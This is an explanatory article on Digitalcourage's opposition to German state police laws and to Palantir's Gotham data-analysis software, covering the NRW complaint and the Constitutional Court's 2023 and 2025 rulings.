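# Digitalcourage's opposition to German police laws and to Palantir data analysis

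## Digitalcourage, German police law and what the software does

Digitalcourage is a German association for civil rights and data protection, based in Bielefeld in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia (NRW). Since 2018 it has campaigned against state laws that let police intervene earlier than they traditionally could, and against software that merges and analyses police databases, above all software from the US company Palantir. The two subjects are connected because police who may act on early signs of danger need a way to find those signs, and linked databases offer one.

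Digitalcourage began in 1987 as FoeBuD and took its present name in 2012. According to its transparency report (*Transparenzbericht*), it took in about €1.5 million in 2024, including €744,000 in donations and €537,000 in membership fees. Most of the rest came from its online shop and from grants. No donor gave more than a tenth of the total. At the end of 2024 it had 21 paid staff, many of them part-time, equivalent to about twelve full-time posts.

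Digitalcourage works through public campaigns, constitutional complaints such as the one against NRW's police law of 2018, and the BigBrotherAwards, a negative prize for privacy violations. It has presented the prize in Germany since 2000, according to its *Transparenzbericht* (2025), and organisers in 19 countries have given awards under the same name. In 2019, two of the German jury's six members came from Digitalcourage, and the others came from a university and from groups such as the Chaos Computer Club, Germany's best-known hackers' association, according to BigBrotherAwards (2019). One of that year's prizes went to Hesse's interior minister for buying Palantir's software.

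### Sixteen police laws and two kinds of danger

Each of Germany's sixteen states has its own police law (Polizeigesetz), which sets out what its officers may do to prevent harm. The Basic Law, the German constitution, leaves to the states whatever it does not assign to the federation, and that includes general policing. The federation legislates only for its own forces, such as the Federal Criminal Police Office. A campaign that stops a bill in one state does not change the law in the other fifteen, but the standards that the Federal Constitutional Court sets in a case about one state apply to all of them.

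Prosecuting crimes is a separate task under a separate law, the federal Code of Criminal Procedure. It begins with the suspicion that someone has committed an offence, and public prosecutors direct it. For example, police law applies when an officer stops a man from setting fire to a house, while the Code applies when an officer looks for the person who burned it down. In practice the two tasks overlap. Bodo Koch, vice-president of the Frankfurt police, led the introduction of Palantir's software in Hesse and described its use at a hearing in Lower Saxony in March 2026. According to the minutes, the Niedersächsischer Landtag's *Niederschrift über die 100* (2026), he said that data analysis under Hesse's police law serves mainly to avert dangers, but that police then use the results for prosecution too.

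The traditional condition for police intervention is a concrete danger (konkrete Gefahr), a situation in which harm to a protected interest, such as life or property, is sufficiently likely in the near future. For example, a man stands outside his former partner's door with a knife and shouts that he will kill her. The officers know who is threatening whom, and where.

Impending danger (drohende Gefahr) is an earlier threshold, met when a person's behaviour suggests a future serious offence whose details are still unclear. In its 2016 judgment on the Federal Criminal Police Office, the Constitutional Court gave the example of someone who enters Germany from a terrorist training camp abroad, when nobody can yet name a target or a date. The court was writing about surveillance to protect especially weighty interests, and much of the later dispute over state police laws concerns how far legislators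 may apply this threshold beyond that context.

### The right at stake, and who can go to court

Informational self-determination is the constitutional right to decide in principle on the disclosure and use of one's own personal data. In its 1983 judgment on the national census, the Constitutional Court derived this right from human dignity and the free development of the personality. Parliaments may restrict it by a clear and proportionate law that serves an overriding public interest. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, stress that automated data analysis is in itself a serious interference with basic rights. Lawful collection of a record therefore does not by itself entitle police to analyse it this way. Legislators can make the interference milder or more severe, above all by choosing which data sets to include, and Bergemann and Kinz find it hard to understand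 why legislators have used this option so little.

Purpose limitation means that police may use data only for the purpose they collected it for, unless a law justifies a new one. If a witness to a burglary leaves a phone number so that a detective can call back, using that number to map contacts in a drugs investigation is a new purpose. For data from intrusive surveillance, the Constitutional Court asks whether police could lawfully collect the same data again, by comparably intrusive means, for the new purpose.

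The main legal question is whether analysis software can respect this rule. Denis Lehmkemper, Lower Saxony's data protection commissioner, told the Niedersächsischer Landtag that merging the databases removes the purpose limitation. Police then store data by person and object rather than by incident, and the data include those of victims, witnesses and bystanders. Palantir's representatives, Josef Korte and Stefanie Kirschke, countered that their platform enforces a common log and a common check on purpose, down to the single data point. They said that when an officer searches several systems by hand, there is often neither.

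These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Lehmkemper was talking about what data enters the merged store and Palantir about who may look at it afterwards. Manuel Atug of AG KRITIS, a group of experts on the security of critical infrastructure, argues that checking access at that point is too late and that police would have to label every record by its purpose before it enters the platform.

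Anyone who believes that a law violates their basic rights may bring a constitutional complaint (Verfassungsbeschwerde) to the Federal Constitutional Court within one year of the law taking effect. They must show that the law already affects them personally and directly. This is hard to prove for secret surveillance, since people rarely learn that police have searched their data, so the court accepts a plausible account of why the measure could well affect them. An association cannot sue on behalf of the public, so campaigners look for individuals, such as journalists or activists, whose work makes a police search likely. Digitalcourage took this approach against the NRW law of 2018. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a litigation group in Berlin, organised the complaints against automated data analysis, including the one that led to the court's 2023 ruling.

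### What Gotham does for a police officer

German police forces store their data in many systems that have grown up separately over years, while the pressure to evaluate the data faster has risen. That makes a ready-made platform attractive, as Esposito and Egbert (2026), in *Palantir und digitale Souveränität*, point out, though it can also tie the police to one supplier. The platform in question is Gotham, the Palantir product underneath three state systems:

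- Hesse: HessenData, 2017
- NRW: DAR, about 2020
- Bavaria: VeRA, 2024

Reports differ on the first two dates. Koch gives 2016 for Hesse, which is probably when the project started. DW's *German police expands use of Palantir surveillance software* (2025) gives 2017, which better fits Palantir's figure of "almost nine years" in March 2026. The NRW date is based on Palantir's statement at the same hearing that police there had worked with the software for six years, which may include time before regular use.

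Koch told the Niedersächsischer Landtag how police handled urgent inquiries before HessenData. After the 2016 attack on the Berlin Christmas market, for example, every state's criminal police office received questions about the attacker, Anis Amri, and his contacts. In Hesse, the state office forwarded them to the regional headquarters, each with its own incompatible databases, and collected the answers. The process took days, and officers copied some results by hand from one system to another.

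Long before any inquiry, technicians set up Gotham by building data pipelines, programs that continuously read the existing police databases and feed their contents into the platform. Atug says that Palantir's employees build the pipelines and so inevitably see the data, but Koch says that a Hessian police team with its own trained staff handles all data integration. Palantir confirms that its engineers work inside police networks while a force introduces the system, after security checks and under police supervision. The servers are in public data centres and, according to Palantir, have no internet connection.

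The platform then sorts the incoming records into a common model, which engineers call an ontology. Atug describes a person as one object in this model, with a name, date of birth, addresses, phone numbers, photos, tattoos and case numbers attached. Cars and phones are objects too. An accident report and a drugs file with the same name and date of birth can thus be attached to the same person, and a phone number that occurs in two files connects the people in them. A technical setting determines how close a match has to be. In *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) criticise Hesse's law for not prescribing a threshold and warn that a false connection can expose someone to police measures over a crime they had nothing to do with.

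To search, an officer in Hesse first fills in a form with the reason for the inquiry and then enters the target's name. The results depend on the officer's role. Koch said that about 20 of the roughly 2,000 users in Hesse can see everything. According to Palantir, the results also depend on the legal ground the officer selects, so a search during a terrorist threat can cover more data than one about a lesser danger. The system logs each access. Koch said that a single inquiry about Amri, five to eight contacts and two vehicles would now take around five minutes, including a check by a second officer. Kurz and colleagues cite a figure of 15,000 uses a year in Hesse, or about 60 per working day.

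Within seconds, the officer sees a profile with the person's name, age, address, fines and criminal record, according to DW. The officer can also open a diagram of the links between people and objects, and trace each item to its source database and the context in which police collected it. Hesse keeps a watch list of people whom police consider capable of serious political violence (Gefährder), and the software automatically alerts the responsible officers when a new offence or piece of information about one of them comes in.

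Koch gave the Niedersächsischer Landtag the clearest example of what the links can yield. Police loaded data from Hesse and NRW into the system and found that two phones had logged into the same Wi-Fi network on Mallorca. This led them to a group of men who were abusing children in a rented house there. Atug replied that such cases are anecdotes and that he knows of no independent criminological evaluation, and nobody at the hearing named one.

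### Which data go in

The best-documented list of data sources is Hesse's, because it is written into the state's police law. Kurz and colleagues write that officers may analyse records of incidents and investigations, entries in police information systems, telecommunications data including who contacted whom and when, data from seized items such as phones, and messages exchanged between police forces. The law excludes only data from bugged homes and from online searches, in which police use a state trojan (Staatstrojaner), a program secretly installed on a device, to search its entire contents. It does not exclude data from source interception (Quellen-TKÜ), the other use of a state trojan, in which police read ongoing communications on the device, where they are not encrypted. A member of the Lower Saxony parliament who had visited the Bavarian police spoke of seven data sets in Bavaria.

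The Hessian law forbids connecting the software directly to internet services but allows officers to import stored material. In 2018 a US agency sent the Hessian police the contents of eight social media accounts, as PDF files of 3,000 to 6,000 pages each. Using the software, officers found passages about weapons and bombs within a weekend. They then arrested a 19-year-old who had a hand grenade at home. This case shows that police imported such data in one investigation, but it doesn't support the impression DW gives, without a source, that scanned social media channels are a standard part of anyone's profile.

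Other sources are possible only in theory. Kurz and colleagues argue that intelligence findings and data from the federal migration office can enter the software through the exchange between authorities, and that patient data can enter because Hessian psychiatric hospitals must warn the police before they discharge certain patients. They infer this from the wording of the laws and cite no instance. Atug mentioned weapons registers and location data from commercial brokers as sources that police could connect, but the example for location data was the US immigration agency ICE.

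### Is this "predictive policing"?

Predictive policing is the use of data to forecast where crimes will occur or who may commit them. German police have done both without Palantir. PRECOBS, a program that Bavaria's police have used, forecasts where burglaries will occur, based on the observation that burglars often strike again nearby within days. It does not require names. With RADAR-iTE, an instrument of the Federal Criminal Police Office, officers answer a fixed set of questions about a known Islamist, and the answers determine a risk level. Linking existing records differs from both kinds of forecast because it produces findings about the past, such as that two suspects used the same phone.

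Critics still use the label for Gotham. In heise's *Police Data Analysis*, Franziska Görlitz, a lawyer at the GFF, rejects the description as mere data matching and speaks of "extremely complex predictive policing or prediction and analysis systems". She argues that people easily get into police files, for instance as witnesses. If the software then shows a connection to a suspect, that connection may be the only reason police take an interest in them, and it may be hard to tell afterwards whether the conclusion that they could be dangerous came from an officer or the software. Singelnstein and Dankenbring (2026) make the point in terms of police law in *Palantir als Türöffner für die Dystopie*, writing that with mass data analysis and risk forecasts, control begins ever earlier, before there is a concrete danger.

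Palantir and the police dispute nearly every part of this. Korte told the Niedersächsischer Landtag that the officer investigates and the system does not even suggest who the suspect might be. Kirschke said that Bavaria's version contains no artificial intelligence or data mining. Koch insisted that officers may enter only the names of suspects and people relevant to averting a danger. Koch himself is in the data because another driver rear-ended him in Marburg. A colleague who looked him up out of curiosity would be breaking the law.

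The police have the stronger argument about the word, judging by the documented use, because Koch described linking and searching, with no calculated risk score. But the police do use the results to judge who may commit a crime. The watch-list alerts serve that purpose, and Christian-Tobias Gerlach of the police union DPolG named the assessment of potential violent offenders as a prime use for such software. The technology doesn't limit the police to linking and searching, either. Korte said that police can connect AI models to the platform if legislators permit it, and Hesse lifted restrictions on AI in its police law in December 2024. Kurz and colleagues object that the Hessian law now covers both simple database queries and self-learning systems, so the depth of the intrusion depends on configuration and updates that outsiders cannot inspect.

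## The 2018 police laws and the complaint against NRW

At about the same time as NRW, several other states also gave their police powers to intervene earlier. Bavaria made impending danger a general ground for police action in 2017 and added further powers in May 2018. Hesse also amended its police law in 2018, partly to give its data analysis software a legal basis. In an opinion on Berlin's police law, GFF (2025) writes that legislators in most German states have considerably widened police powers in recent years, partly by allowing police to use existing powers before a concrete danger exists.

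### The bill and the protests

NRW's government, a coalition of the conservative CDU and the liberal FDP, introduced its bill in spring 2018. Interior Minister Herbert Reul called it "Sicherheitspaket I" (security package I). The main new powers were:

- stops without suspicion, in areas that the police themselves designate
- video surveillance of more public places, provided that officers can intervene at once
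- interception of telecommunications, including source interception with a state trojan
- orders that forbid people to enter or leave certain places or to contact certain people
- longer custody, including up to seven days to identify someone who deliberately conceals who they are

The government justified the package mainly by citing terrorism. In passages quoted in Digitalcourage's (2018) opinion for the state parliament, the government said that terrorists, above all Islamists, were carrying out attacks in Germany and that it felt obliged to take all suitable and appropriate measures. *Trojaner I*, Kemper's (2026) case note on the later court decision, reports that the government also justified interception by citing everyday crime, which it said was increasingly organised. Police could use source interception to get round the default encryption of messengers such as WhatsApp and Signal.

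Digitalcourage campaigned with a coalition called "Nein zum neuen Polizeigesetz NRW" (No to the new NRW police law). On 7 July 2018, up to 18,000 people, by the organisers' count, demonstrated in Düsseldorf, the state capital. Digitalcourage also ran an appeal against what it called domestic armament, and about 4,600 people had signed it by early November.

By then the governing parties had tabled amendments. The amendments deleted the definition of impending danger and instead used a list of crimes to define terrorism. They also required police to document each use of a trojan and added safeguards for the core of private life, meaning intimate matters that the state may not spy on at all. Digitalcourage praised the parties for listening to public criticism but thought the changes insufficient. Opponents protested again in December. Parliament passed the law that month, and it took effect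 on 20 December 2018.

### What Digitalcourage objected to

Digitalcourage's opinion is dated 9 November 2018, after the amendments and before the vote. Its main legal argument was that the governing parties had only moved the disputed threshold elsewhere. The term "impending danger" was gone, but under § 20c police could still intercept the communications of anyone whose behaviour made it sufficiently probable that they would commit a terrorist offence within a foreseeable period. Police needed to know only what kind of act it would be. Digitalcourage cited the law professor Clemens Arzt, who had called this the probability of a probability of harm. It argued that nobody could know on what basis police would make such a forecast, and that people who cannot tell which behaviour attracts surveillance become careful about what they read and say.

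As Digitalcourage said, § 20c as enacted contains this threshold, in wording that closely follows the Constitutional Court's 2016 judgment on the Federal Criminal Police Office. This made the threshold hard to challenge, because the court had accepted the formula for preventing terrorism. Digitalcourage replied that NRW was using as its ordinary standard a formula the court had barely tolerated in exceptional cases.

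Digitalcourage's objection to trojans was more practical. To get one onto a phone, police exploit a security flaw in its software. Until the manufacturer learns of the flaw and fixes it, criminals and foreign intelligence services can use it too. Digitalcourage therefore demanded that NRW's authorities report every flaw they learn of. It also pointed out that in 2008 the Constitutional Court had struck down an earlier NRW law that let the state's domestic intelligence agency use trojans. In the same judgment, the court recognised a basic right to the confidentiality and integrity of IT systems, now known as the IT system right.

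The safeguards for private life seemed contradictory to Digitalcourage. If police had to break off whenever something intimate came up, it could imagine only very artificial cases in which they could lawfully use a trojan. The enacted text is looser. Police may not begin surveillance if they expect to obtain nothing but intimate material, which is rarely the case with a private phone. They must interrupt it only when someone is following the communication live. If the software merely records, they must delete the intimate passages afterwards. Police can therefore use trojans, but the protection is weaker than Digitalcourage had assumed, and the 2019 complaint attacked it for that reason.

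Digitalcourage pointed out that the bill did not tie the stops to terrorism. They depended on an older list of offences that includes breaches of drug and residence law, and the association feared that police would use residence law as a reason to stop people by their appearance. It exaggerated when it added that anyone who left their identity card at home would risk a week in custody. The week applied to people who deliberately conceal their identity, as the association acknowledged elsewhere in the same opinion. There it asked the better question of how an officer is supposed to tell whether the concealment is deliberate.

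Digitalcourage also complained that the government had offered no evidence that the bill's measures would work. It asked parliament to suspend the bill until the government supplied this evidence, a threat assessment and an overall account of the surveillance powers already in force. As an example of a milder measure, it cited a park in Bielefeld where cutting back hedges and adding lights had reduced crime before any cameras were installed.

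Its own figures were less convincing. Recorded crime in NRW had fallen by 6.5% in 2017, and the national crime rate was at its lowest in 25 years, but such totals consist largely of offences like theft and fraud and are a poor measure of the risk of a rare attack. Parliament did require the government to evaluate § 20c by the end of 2022, and the section was due to expire a year later. But it was still in force when the Constitutional Court ruled on it in 2025.

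### Would flat tyres count as terrorism?

The best-known example in the opinion concerns the list of crimes in § 8(4), which defines terrorist offences for the whole police law. Digitalcourage accepted some of the entries but objected to those on damage to property, such as § 305a of the Criminal Code, which covers the destruction of important work equipment. It cited a 1981 decision by the Higher Regional Court in Hamm that even letting the air out of a police car's tyres can be punishable under § 305a. Digitalcourage said that this was not terrorism by any common definition, and that such offences were trivial compared with the measures they could justify.

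§ 305a is on the list that parliament enacted, but a listed crime is a terrorist offence only if it also meets conditions on intent and severity. *Verfassungsbeschwerde* (Roggenkamp, 2019) reproduces the full text of § 8(4), which sets out these conditions. The perpetrator must aim to intimidate the population considerably, to coerce an authority or international organisation by force or threats, or to destroy or considerably impair the basic structures of a state or such an organisation. The act must also be capable of seriously damaging a state or an international organisation through the way it is committed or its effects.

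The example of letting down a patrol car's tyres does not fit the enacted law. Someone who does it out of anger over a fine meets neither condition. A protester who does it to keep the police from clearing a camp may want to coerce an authority, but a flat tyre cannot seriously damage a state. Serious damage would require something like disabling a city's emergency vehicles during an attack.

A narrower objection still stands, because police use § 20c before anyone has committed the offence, so they and the judge have to predict the act, the intent behind it and the damage it could do. That is much harder with, say, a political group that talks about sabotaging a telephone exchange. Disrupting telecommunications is also a listed offence, and lawyers can argue at length about when an act considerably impairs the economic structures of a state. Roggenkamp made this point in the complaint, calling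 the additional conditions too vague to correct an overly broad list.

### The complaint of October 2019

Jan Dirk Roggenkamp, a law professor, filed the constitutional complaint on behalf of six people on 30 October 2019, within the one-year limit. Digitalcourage organised the complaint and published a copy without the complainants' names. The Grundrechtekomitee's *Einreichung Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen Polizeigesetz NRW* (2019) identifies one of them as Michèle Winkler, who worked for a civil rights group in Cologne that had also joined the protests. Kemper reports that, to show the law affected them personally, the complainants said they had come to the attention of the police through activism, including climate activism, or were in contact with people or groups that the domestic intelligence agencies list as extremist.

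Roggenkamp asked the court to strike down only § 20c and the definition of terrorist offences in § 8(4). He did not challenge the stops, cameras, contact bans or longer custody, although these had been a large part of the protest. The clause on data analysis, § 23(6), did not yet exist.

Much of the complaint concerns how far interception reaches today. When people used telephones mainly to talk, police who tapped a line heard conversations. Now they receive everything a device sends and fetches, including each search query and voice command, as Winkler explained in the Grundrechtekomitee's statement. Stored files also become communication when a phone constantly copies its contents to a cloud service. Roggenkamp concluded that source interception amounts in practice to an online search of the whole device, and that the court should judge it under the stricter IT system right.

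He also accused the legislators of "copy and paste" because they had adopted the court's formula for the threshold without making it precise enough for a statute. The complaint also addressed the weak protection of intimate material, the surveillance of third parties and the risk to IT security.

Winkler added that police could read even messages that a person types but never sends. The law does not allow this, because § 20c(2) requires technical measures to ensure that the software records only ongoing communication. The dispute was about whether any software can reliably keep to that limit. Digitalcourage considered this technically impossible, according to heise online's *Constitutional Court*.

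### Why the court rejected it

The Constitutional Court decided the case (1 BvR 2466/19) on 24 June 2025, nearly six years later. Lawyers call the decision Trojaner I. The court dismissed part of the complaint as inadmissible and rejected the rest as unfounded.

The inadmissible part concerned security flaws, which Digitalcourage had been warning about since 2018. The complainants argued that the state has a duty to protect people's devices and must therefore restrict its own hacking, especially its practice of keeping flaws secret. According to Kemper, the court found that they had not sufficiently examined the existing rules on data protection and cybersecurity. A complaint organised by the GFF against Baden-Württemberg's police law failed in 2021 for much the same reason. Nicolas Ziegler, a legal commentator cited by Kemper, calls the court's approach excessively strict and says it leaves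 a gap in legal protection. He has a point, since unpatched flaws endanger everyone who uses the software, and the court has still not decided whether NRW does enough about them.

The court largely accepted the complainants' arguments about the basic rights at stake. It had previously treated source interception like an ordinary wiretap and measured it only against the secrecy of telecommunications. It now held that police also interfere with the IT system right as soon as they break into a device, even if they read only ongoing messages. It also extended the secrecy of telecommunications to web browsing and data exchanged with cloud services.

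This did not help them against § 20c. The court allows police to act on less certain harm only if the interest they are protecting is more important. Under § 20c police may intercept communications if there is a present danger to someone's life or physical safety, or to the existence or security of the federation or a state. Without a present danger, they may do so only to prevent terrorist offences. The court found these interests important enough to justify action before a concrete danger exists.

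The court also accepted the list of crimes in § 8(4). It held that legislators may include a less serious crime if the law requires police to establish that the act would be terrorist in the individual case. The conditions on intent and severity that rule out the tyre example were therefore also part of why the court upheld the law. The court did not doubt that interception is suitable and necessary, given the threat from terrorism and organised crime, so the lack of evidence that Digitalcourage had criticised in 2018 did not affect the result.

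A few months earlier, on 14 November 2024, the Federal Constitutional Court had ruled on an older NRW power after a referral from the Federal Administrative Court. It objected that police could observe people over long periods and secretly photograph them merely because facts suggested that they wanted to commit a serious crime. According to the Court's *Long-term observations involving the taking and recording of images* (2025), police need at least facts that point to a certain kind of incident, a foreseeable period and particular people. This requirement is close to the formula in § 20c. Police could keep using the power until the end of 2025 at the latest, but only if they met this requirement.

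### What the parallel complaint achieved

The court decided a second complaint linked to Digitalcourage, Trojaner II (1 BvR 180/23), on the same day as Trojaner I. It concerned the federal Code of Criminal Procedure, which has allowed investigators to use state trojans since August 2017. Press reports have mixed up the two cases, and heise online swaps their file numbers.

The court does not name the five complainants. According to the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Teilweise Verfassungswidrigkeit der strafprozessualen Ermächtigungen zur Quellen-Telekommunikationsüberwachung und zur Online-Durchsuchung* (2025), three were lawyers, and the domestic intelligence agency had watched one of them from 1970 to 2008. The other two ran a server for Tor, a network that lets people use the internet anonymously. Because criminals use such servers too, investigators had repeatedly accused one of them of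 serious crimes and searched his home.

This complaint succeeded in part. In criminal investigations, police could use source interception for a long list of offences, some with a maximum sentence of three years or less. The court declared the power void for these lesser offences because they are too minor to justify such a serious intrusion. An offence is serious enough if the maximum sentence is more than five years. If the maximum is exactly five years, it depends on what the offence protects, how it is committed and what its consequences are. NRW's law avoided this problem because it ties interception to grave dangers and terrorism.

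The court also found the rule on online searches unconstitutional, but for a formal reason. A law that restricts certain basic rights must name them, and this one did not mention the secrecy of telecommunications. The rule stays in force until the federal parliament replaces it. The court ordered the federal government to reimburse two of the complainants for a third of their expenses and two others for a sixth, which gives a rough measure of their success. The complainants from Digitalcourage said they were satisfied, and the police union GdP also welcomed the outcome.

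Investigators rarely use source interception. In 2022 German courts ordered it in 94 criminal cases, and police carried it out in 49, according to figures the federal government gave the Bundesverfassungsgericht. These figures exclude preventive use under state police laws. In heise online's *State Trojan ruling*, the GFF lawyer David Werdermann said it remains to be seen whether the decision will restrict investigators. Suspected drug offences are the main reason for these measures, but the exact offences are not public.

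## The Hesse awards and the 2023 ruling on data analysis

Hesse was the first German state to buy Palantir's software and the first to create a legal basis for using it. The police bought Gotham in 2017 and were already running it as HessenData when parliament passed that legal basis, § 25a of the state's police law (HSOG), in summer 2018. Hesse's politicians received BigBrotherAwards in 2018 and 2019, and the GFF challenged § 25a before the Federal Constitutional Court.

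### Two awards in two years

The 2018 award went to the parliamentary groups of the CDU and the Greens, which governed Hesse together, for a bill on the state's domestic intelligence agency and its police. Rolf Gössner, who represented the International League for Human Rights on the jury, gave the speech. Jury members research the cases they present. In *Politics (2018)*, Gössner objected mainly to the new powers the bill would give the agency to recruit convicted criminals as informants, store data on children under 14 and vet the staff of state-funded projects against extremism.

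The police would be able to put electronic tags on people who had committed no crime, for three months at a time and with no limit on extensions. The condition for tagging was a version of "impending danger", which Gössner read out and said could hardly be vaguer.

He also reminded the Greens that they had promised in their election campaign not to allow preventive online searches. The party's members had voted against the plans, but its parliamentary group went ahead with them, citing terrorism. The audience in Bielefeld's theatre also gave the two groups its own prize, according to Gössner (2018).

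The 2018 speech did not mention Palantir or data analysis. In *German Big Brother Awards*, Digitalcourage's report on the next ceremony, Lisken (2019) calls the legal basis for Palantir's software a late addition to the police law. At that ceremony, on 8 June 2019, Interior Minister Peter Beuth received an award for buying and using the software, the first time the same state's coalition had won twice in a row. Gössner spoke again, and Beuth won about half of the audience vote, both in the theatre and online. Beuth did not collect the prize. Companies such as Microsoft and Telekom have collected theirs, but Gössner (2021) recalls in *Datenkraken im Öffentlichen Dienst* that no minister or head of a security agency came in the first twenty years.

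### How well did the 2019 charges hold up?

The charge about the price is the best documented. Gössner reported in *Authorities & Administration* (2019) that an official notice put the software's value at €0.01 before VAT. The ministry admitted to Spiegel Online that this was "not the actual price" but refused to give the real one, citing the state's public security interests. Gössner guessed that the software cost millions.

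He also accused the ministry of tailoring the tender to Palantir although alternatives existed. Beuth and a delegation had visited the company in Silicon Valley in May 2016. According to a police technology website that Gössner cited, they had been looking for software to fight cybercrime before the trip, but afterwards they wanted it to fight terrorism and considered only Palantir. This sequence supports the suspicion but does not prove that the contract was unlawful. A committee of inquiry in the state parliament investigated that question for months, and Gössner acknowledged that it remained unresolved.

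Gössner said that up to six Palantir developers had installed the software using their own laptops and that the company had maintenance access. A US surveillance law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, can oblige US companies to hand over data on foreigners. He inferred that nobody could rule out a flow of Hessian police data to the US, but he named no instance of it. The Hessischer Landtag's inquiry report has chapters on Palantir employees' access to the state's servers and on preventing data from leaving them. Palantir later described two precautions in Lower Saxony, offline servers and police supervision of its engineers, which make a secret transfer harder. But a US order could still cover whatever the company's staff can reach during maintenance.

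Gössner also objected that the software's algorithms are a trade secret. As evidence that nobody outside the police and the ministry could check them, he cited the technical director of the state data centre that houses the servers. The director had told the inquiry that he could not see which data the software processed or who had access. His testimony shows that the data centre did not supervise the software, but it shows little about how well the police understood it. The Hessian authorities later repeatedly assured the Constitutional Court that they used no artificial intelligence.

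The charge that HessenData abolished purpose limitation mixes a fact with a legal conclusion. The software did join files on the prosecution of crimes with files on their prevention. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), the ministry said that three databases fed the platform automatically:

- POLAS, with data from criminal investigations
- CRIME-ST, with data stored for preventive purposes
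- ComVor, the case management system, with records of almost everything the police deal with

The government denied that this abolished purpose limitation, saying that the general rules on further use still applied and that officers saw only what their role allowed. But everyone at the court's hearing agreed that the police were not labelling the data in practice, and it is hard to see how they could enforce those rules without labels.

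Gössner was right that ComVor brings in bystanders, since it includes witnesses, people who file complaints and people involved in road accidents. The ministry answered that nobody in the system was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because anyone officers had recorded counted as involved. Gössner also warned that a chance connection could lead to surveillance with a state trojan, an electronic tag or custody. Hesse's law allowed all of these measures, but he gave no example of a chance connection leading to any of them.

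He said the software could automatically retrieve information from Facebook, WhatsApp and similar services, but the ministry told the court that the platform had no direct access to social networks and that importing such data required a court order. Registers held by other authorities were not connected automatically either, although officers could request data from them.

### Who went to court?

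The GFF filed the Hesse complaint in 2019, after the second award. Its partners were the civil rights group Humanistische Union, the data protection group dieDatenschützer Rhein Main and FIfF, an association of computer scientists. The GFF's *Police Act and Constitution Protection Act Hesse* names four of the seven complainants: the journalist Franz-Josef Hanke, the lawyer Seda Başay-Yıldız, the internet industry representative Klaus Landefeld, and Silvia Gingold, a retired teacher whom the domestic intelligence agency has watched since her youth. The complaint also challenged state trojans and the intelligence law. The 2023 judgment, which deals only with data analysis, lists five complainants.

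The Hamburg complaint followed in November 2020. The GFF's partners there were a journalists' union, the Hamburg branch of the Humanistische Union, a group of critical law students and an association of democratic lawyers, according to the GFF's *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution*. The complainants included the defence lawyer Britta Eder and several journalists. Hamburg had copied most of § 25a into § 49 of its police data law but had never used its version.

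Digitalcourage appears to have had no formal role in either case. The GFF does not list it as a partner or funder, and does not describe any of the complainants it names as representing Digitalcourage. The court heard the federal, Hesse and Hamburg data protection commissioners as experts, along with Constanze Kurz for the Chaos Computer Club.

Digitalcourage was connected to the Hesse case through people and arguments. The Humanistische Union, FIfF and the Chaos Computer Club had all belonged to the award project over the years. FIfF reprinted Gössner's 2019 speech in its journal as *Kategorie Behörden & Verwaltung*. Gössner had based the charge about purpose limitation on an article by the law professor Tobias Singelnstein, who then represented the Hesse complainants in court. When the groups announced their complaint in the Humanistische Union's *Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen Polizeigesetz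 und Verfassungsschutzgesetz Hessen eingelegt*, they pointed out that Hesse's government had already won two BigBrotherAwards for the powers they were challenging.

### How the court reasoned

§ 25a let the police analyse stored data in "justified individual cases", either to prevent serious crimes or to avert a danger to certain legal interests. The serious crimes were those on a list in the Code of Criminal Procedure that also determines when investigators may tap a phone. The ministry said that officers used the platform in about 14,000 cases a year, 12,000 of them to prevent crimes.

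The Federal Constitutional Court's ruling of 16 February 2023 covered only the power to prevent crimes. The court found that the complainants had not sufficiently substantiated their other objections, including those about purpose limitation.

The court found that analysing police data with the software is a new interference with informational self-determination and needs its own justification. The governments had described the software as a continuation of ordinary police work with more computing power. The court agreed that police have always combined information from different sources. But purpose limitation dates from a time when people read the files, and the amount of work they could do limited what they could find out. The software is meant to remove that limit. It uses data beyond the purpose for which police collected them, and it can produce new knowledge about a person, up to something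 close to a full profile. The interference affects everyone whose data the software processes.

The seriousness of the interference depends on the data and the method. It increases with the amount of data the police may include. It also matters whether the data come from intrusive surveillance, whether they concern people whom nobody suspects, and whether they flow in automatically or officers add them by hand. The federal data protection commissioner told the court that a single radio cell query, which shows which phones were in an area at a certain time, yields around 100,000 pieces of data. Hesse's commissioner said that two years' worth of data from such queries was accessible. The ministry replied that it used such data only to avert dangers, not to prevent crimes, but § 25a did not clearly require this restraint.

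The court considered a search for a known name or number plate relatively mild. An open search for statistical anomalies is more serious, because officers have no facts pointing to a particular person. The most serious methods are self-learning systems and programs that rate how dangerous somebody is. Analysis that identifies only dangerous places is milder. The court also counted in the software's favour that it compares records within seconds and that people without a match usually notice no consequences.

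**The more serious the interference, the stricter the conditions.** The court set out roughly three levels:

| What the analysis can do | What the law must require |
|---|---|
| Interfere seriously, for example by producing profiles or exposing bystanders to investigation | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life, liberty or the security of the state |
| Interfere less seriously, because the law limits data and methods | Either an identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or a lower threshold if the interest is particularly weighty |
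| Reveal no more than officers could find out by hand, or identify only dangerous places | In some circumstances, only purpose limitation |

The court uses the term "identifiable danger" (konkretisierte Gefahr) for the threshold usually called "impending danger" in the debate about police laws. The GFF had argued that such data analysis requires a concrete danger, so the court set a lower threshold than the complainants wanted.

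The two clauses set almost no limits. Neither specified which data sets the police could use or distinguished suspects from witnesses, and their wording also allowed self-learning systems and automatic ratings of people. Hesse objected that its police did none of this and that the technology was not capable of some of it. The court replied that it has to judge what a law permits, whatever the police currently do with it. Hamburg had tried to rule out such methods by writing "data interpretation" instead of "data analysis", but the court saw no significant difference between the terms.

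Powers this broad required an identifiable danger, but the clauses required only a justified individual case. Hesse's police were somewhat stricter in practice. They first needed a suspicion that someone had committed a listed crime, and then a forecast that similar crimes would follow. The court found this insufficient because the practice was not written into the law, it was not aimed at an identifiable danger, and for some types of crime the police simply assumed that there would be more. The list of crimes was also a problem because it included acts of preparation, which can be punishable before anyone is in danger.

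### What changed in Hesse and Hamburg

The court declared Hamburg's clause void at once, since nothing suggested the police there planned to use it soon. In Hesse it let the power continue until 30 September 2023 at the latest, because the police relied on it and had not used its most far-reaching possibilities. Until then, they had to suspect a particularly serious crime and expect similar ones that would endanger people's lives or physical safety, or the existence or security of the state. They also had to justify each analysis in writing and leave out data from wiretaps, undercover officers and other intrusive measures.

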